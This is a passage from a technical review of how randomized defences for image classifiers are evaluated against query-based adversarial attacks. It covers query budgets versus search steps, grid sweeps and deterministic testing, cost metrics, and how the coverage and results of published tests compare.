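An attacker can try several attacks on the same image, so the tester should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Published worst-case figures usually give the success rate of the best single attack. Javeri and colleagues, for example, report the higher of two success rates. For gradient confusion, the rates were 24.04% and 30.12%, so the share of images that fell to at least one attack could be anywhere from 30.12% to 54.16%, depending on how many fell to both. For random scaling, the range is 36.19% to 59.74%. Because the two ranges overlap, we can't tell from these rates which defence did better against an attacker who tries both attacks.

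Combining attacks uses more queries, and the report should give the total across all attacks. It also makes the check with fresh draws more important, because every extra attack gives the noise more chances to cause an error by chance alone.

### Search steps are not queries

An attacker who averages ten answers per point uses ten queries for each search step. A test can hold either the number of steps or the number of queries constant, and this choice can greatly change how robust the defence appears. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* contains enough results to compare the two approaches. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 under the Square attack, with both kinds of noise set to reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount.

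| Answers averaged | Total queries | Search steps | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 30.6% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 100 | 30.2% | 46.7% |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 10,000 | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 3.2% | 23.1% |

When both attacks use 10,000 queries, averaging lowers accuracy with feature noise from 58.4% to 23.1%. This comparison is fairer than giving both attacks 1,000 steps, because averaging then uses ten times as many queries. Without averaging, accuracy is 61.0% after 1,000 steps, so the extra queries explain little of the drop. The paper's main comparison gives the 58.4% figure, which greatly overstates the protection against an attacker who averages.

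A paper should therefore state both numbers. Dashtbani and colleagues write that 10,000 queries with 100 repeats allow 500 steps, but 10,000 divided by 100 is 100, so it is hard to tell which limit applied to their tests with many repeats.

### Testing a version without fresh randomness

Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence should also test a deterministic version, for example by fixing the random seed. The noise then stops changing, so the tester can use ordinary attacks to see whether the defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find.

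RND with fixed noise offers almost no protection against score-based attacks. This shows that the protection depends on fresh noise, and therefore on how many queries the attacker can make. RND can still serve its purpose, which is to hide adversarial examples from attackers with limited queries.

Lucas and colleagues also propose a way to check whether an attack on a deterministic model is missing adversarial examples. Their subspace grid sweep has four steps. The tester

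1. picks between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images;
2. places evenly spaced points along each direction, within the perturbation budget;
3. runs the model at every combination of these points and looks for wrong labels;
4. runs a white-box gradient attack that can move only in the same directions.

If the sweep finds wrong labels where the gradient attack finds none, the attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

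They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. The table shows how many vulnerable images each method found, out of all those that at least one method found.

| Method | Undefended | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid sweep | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| Gradient attack, one start | 92% | 63% |
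| Gradient attack, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

The defence made adversarial examples harder to find with gradients. A gradient attack with 20 starts found every vulnerable image on the undefended model, but on the defended model it missed some that the sweep found. The gap was widest in six dimensions, where the attack found 83% of the vulnerable images and the sweep found all of them.

The sweep covers only a tiny part of the space. With B points along each of K directions, it needs up to Bᴷ runs of the model, so nine points in each of six directions can take 531,441 runs. Testing just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take more than 10⁹²⁴. The grid can also miss small regions between its points, so Lucas and colleagues added random points. A sweep can expose a weak attack, but finding no wrong labels doesn't prove that a model is robust.

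Defences that alter only the scores leave the labels and the model's internal gradients intact, so the original comparison would give the same result with or without the defence. A tester could instead confine a score-based attack to the chosen directions and check whether it finds the wrong labels that the sweep found.

### Measuring the cost

A single clean-accuracy figure says little about what a random defence costs its users. A fuller report would include:

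- **Clean accuracy over repeated runs**, with the average, the spread and the results for each class. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.7 points with 1,000 images and 0.2 with 10,000, so a small test set can't reliably measure a loss of half a point.
- **Label consistency**, meaning the share of images that get the same label on every one of, say, 100 passes.
- **Calibration error over repeated runs.** For random scaling with the narrower range, Dashtbani and colleagues measured errors from 0.0331 to 0.0429 in five runs on the same images.
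- **Latency**, with and without the defence on the same hardware, for single images and for batches. The slowest queries matter as well as the average, especially if the defence uses a solver.
- **Preparation**, including fine-tuning, training extra networks and searching for a noise level.

It is easiest to compare defences when they cost the same accuracy, as in the feature-noise experiments.

### What the published tests covered

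The table applies these checks to the papers that introduced five of the defences. A dash means the main paper reports no such test on its own defence.

| Check | RND | Feature noise | Random scaling | Dashed line | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | first negative margin | wrong mean output | wrong label (never random) | wrong label (never random) | wrong label (never random) |
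| Largest query limit without repeats | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Score-based attacks | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Different attack steps | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Most answers averaged | 10 (more in supplement) | 10 | 100 | – | 10 |
| Different acceptance rules | – | – | – | 4 rules | Pendulum |
| Label-only attacks | in supplement | 2 | – | – | – |
| Transfer attacks | – | – | – | – | – |
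| Worst result per image | – | – | – | – | – |
| Calibration error | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Added time per query | – | – | – | "negligible", not measured | about 15% |

The 2026 papers tried new acceptance rules and more repeats, but none varied the attack step, which was the most effective change against RND in 2021. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, chance alone can move a result by about three percentage points in either direction.

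These differences help explain why results for the same defence disagree. All figures below are for the Square attack without averaging, run against RND at ν = 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Test | Images | Query limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashtbani and colleagues, baseline for averaging | 2,000 | 1,000 | 56.76% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues, comparison of query limits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76.10% |
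| Javeri and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80.52% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues, comparison of query limits | 1,000 | 10,000 | 86.39% |
| Dashtbani and colleagues, main experiment | 1,000 | 10,000 | 89.84% |

If the 76.10% is a share of all 1,000 images, it becomes about 79% when only correctly classified images count, which is close to Javeri and colleagues' result. The higher query limit accounts for some of the remaining rise to between 86% and 90%. Neither difference explains the 56.76%, which comes from the same attack, noise level and query limit as the 76.10%. Publishing the queries and labels for each image would let other researchers look for the cause.
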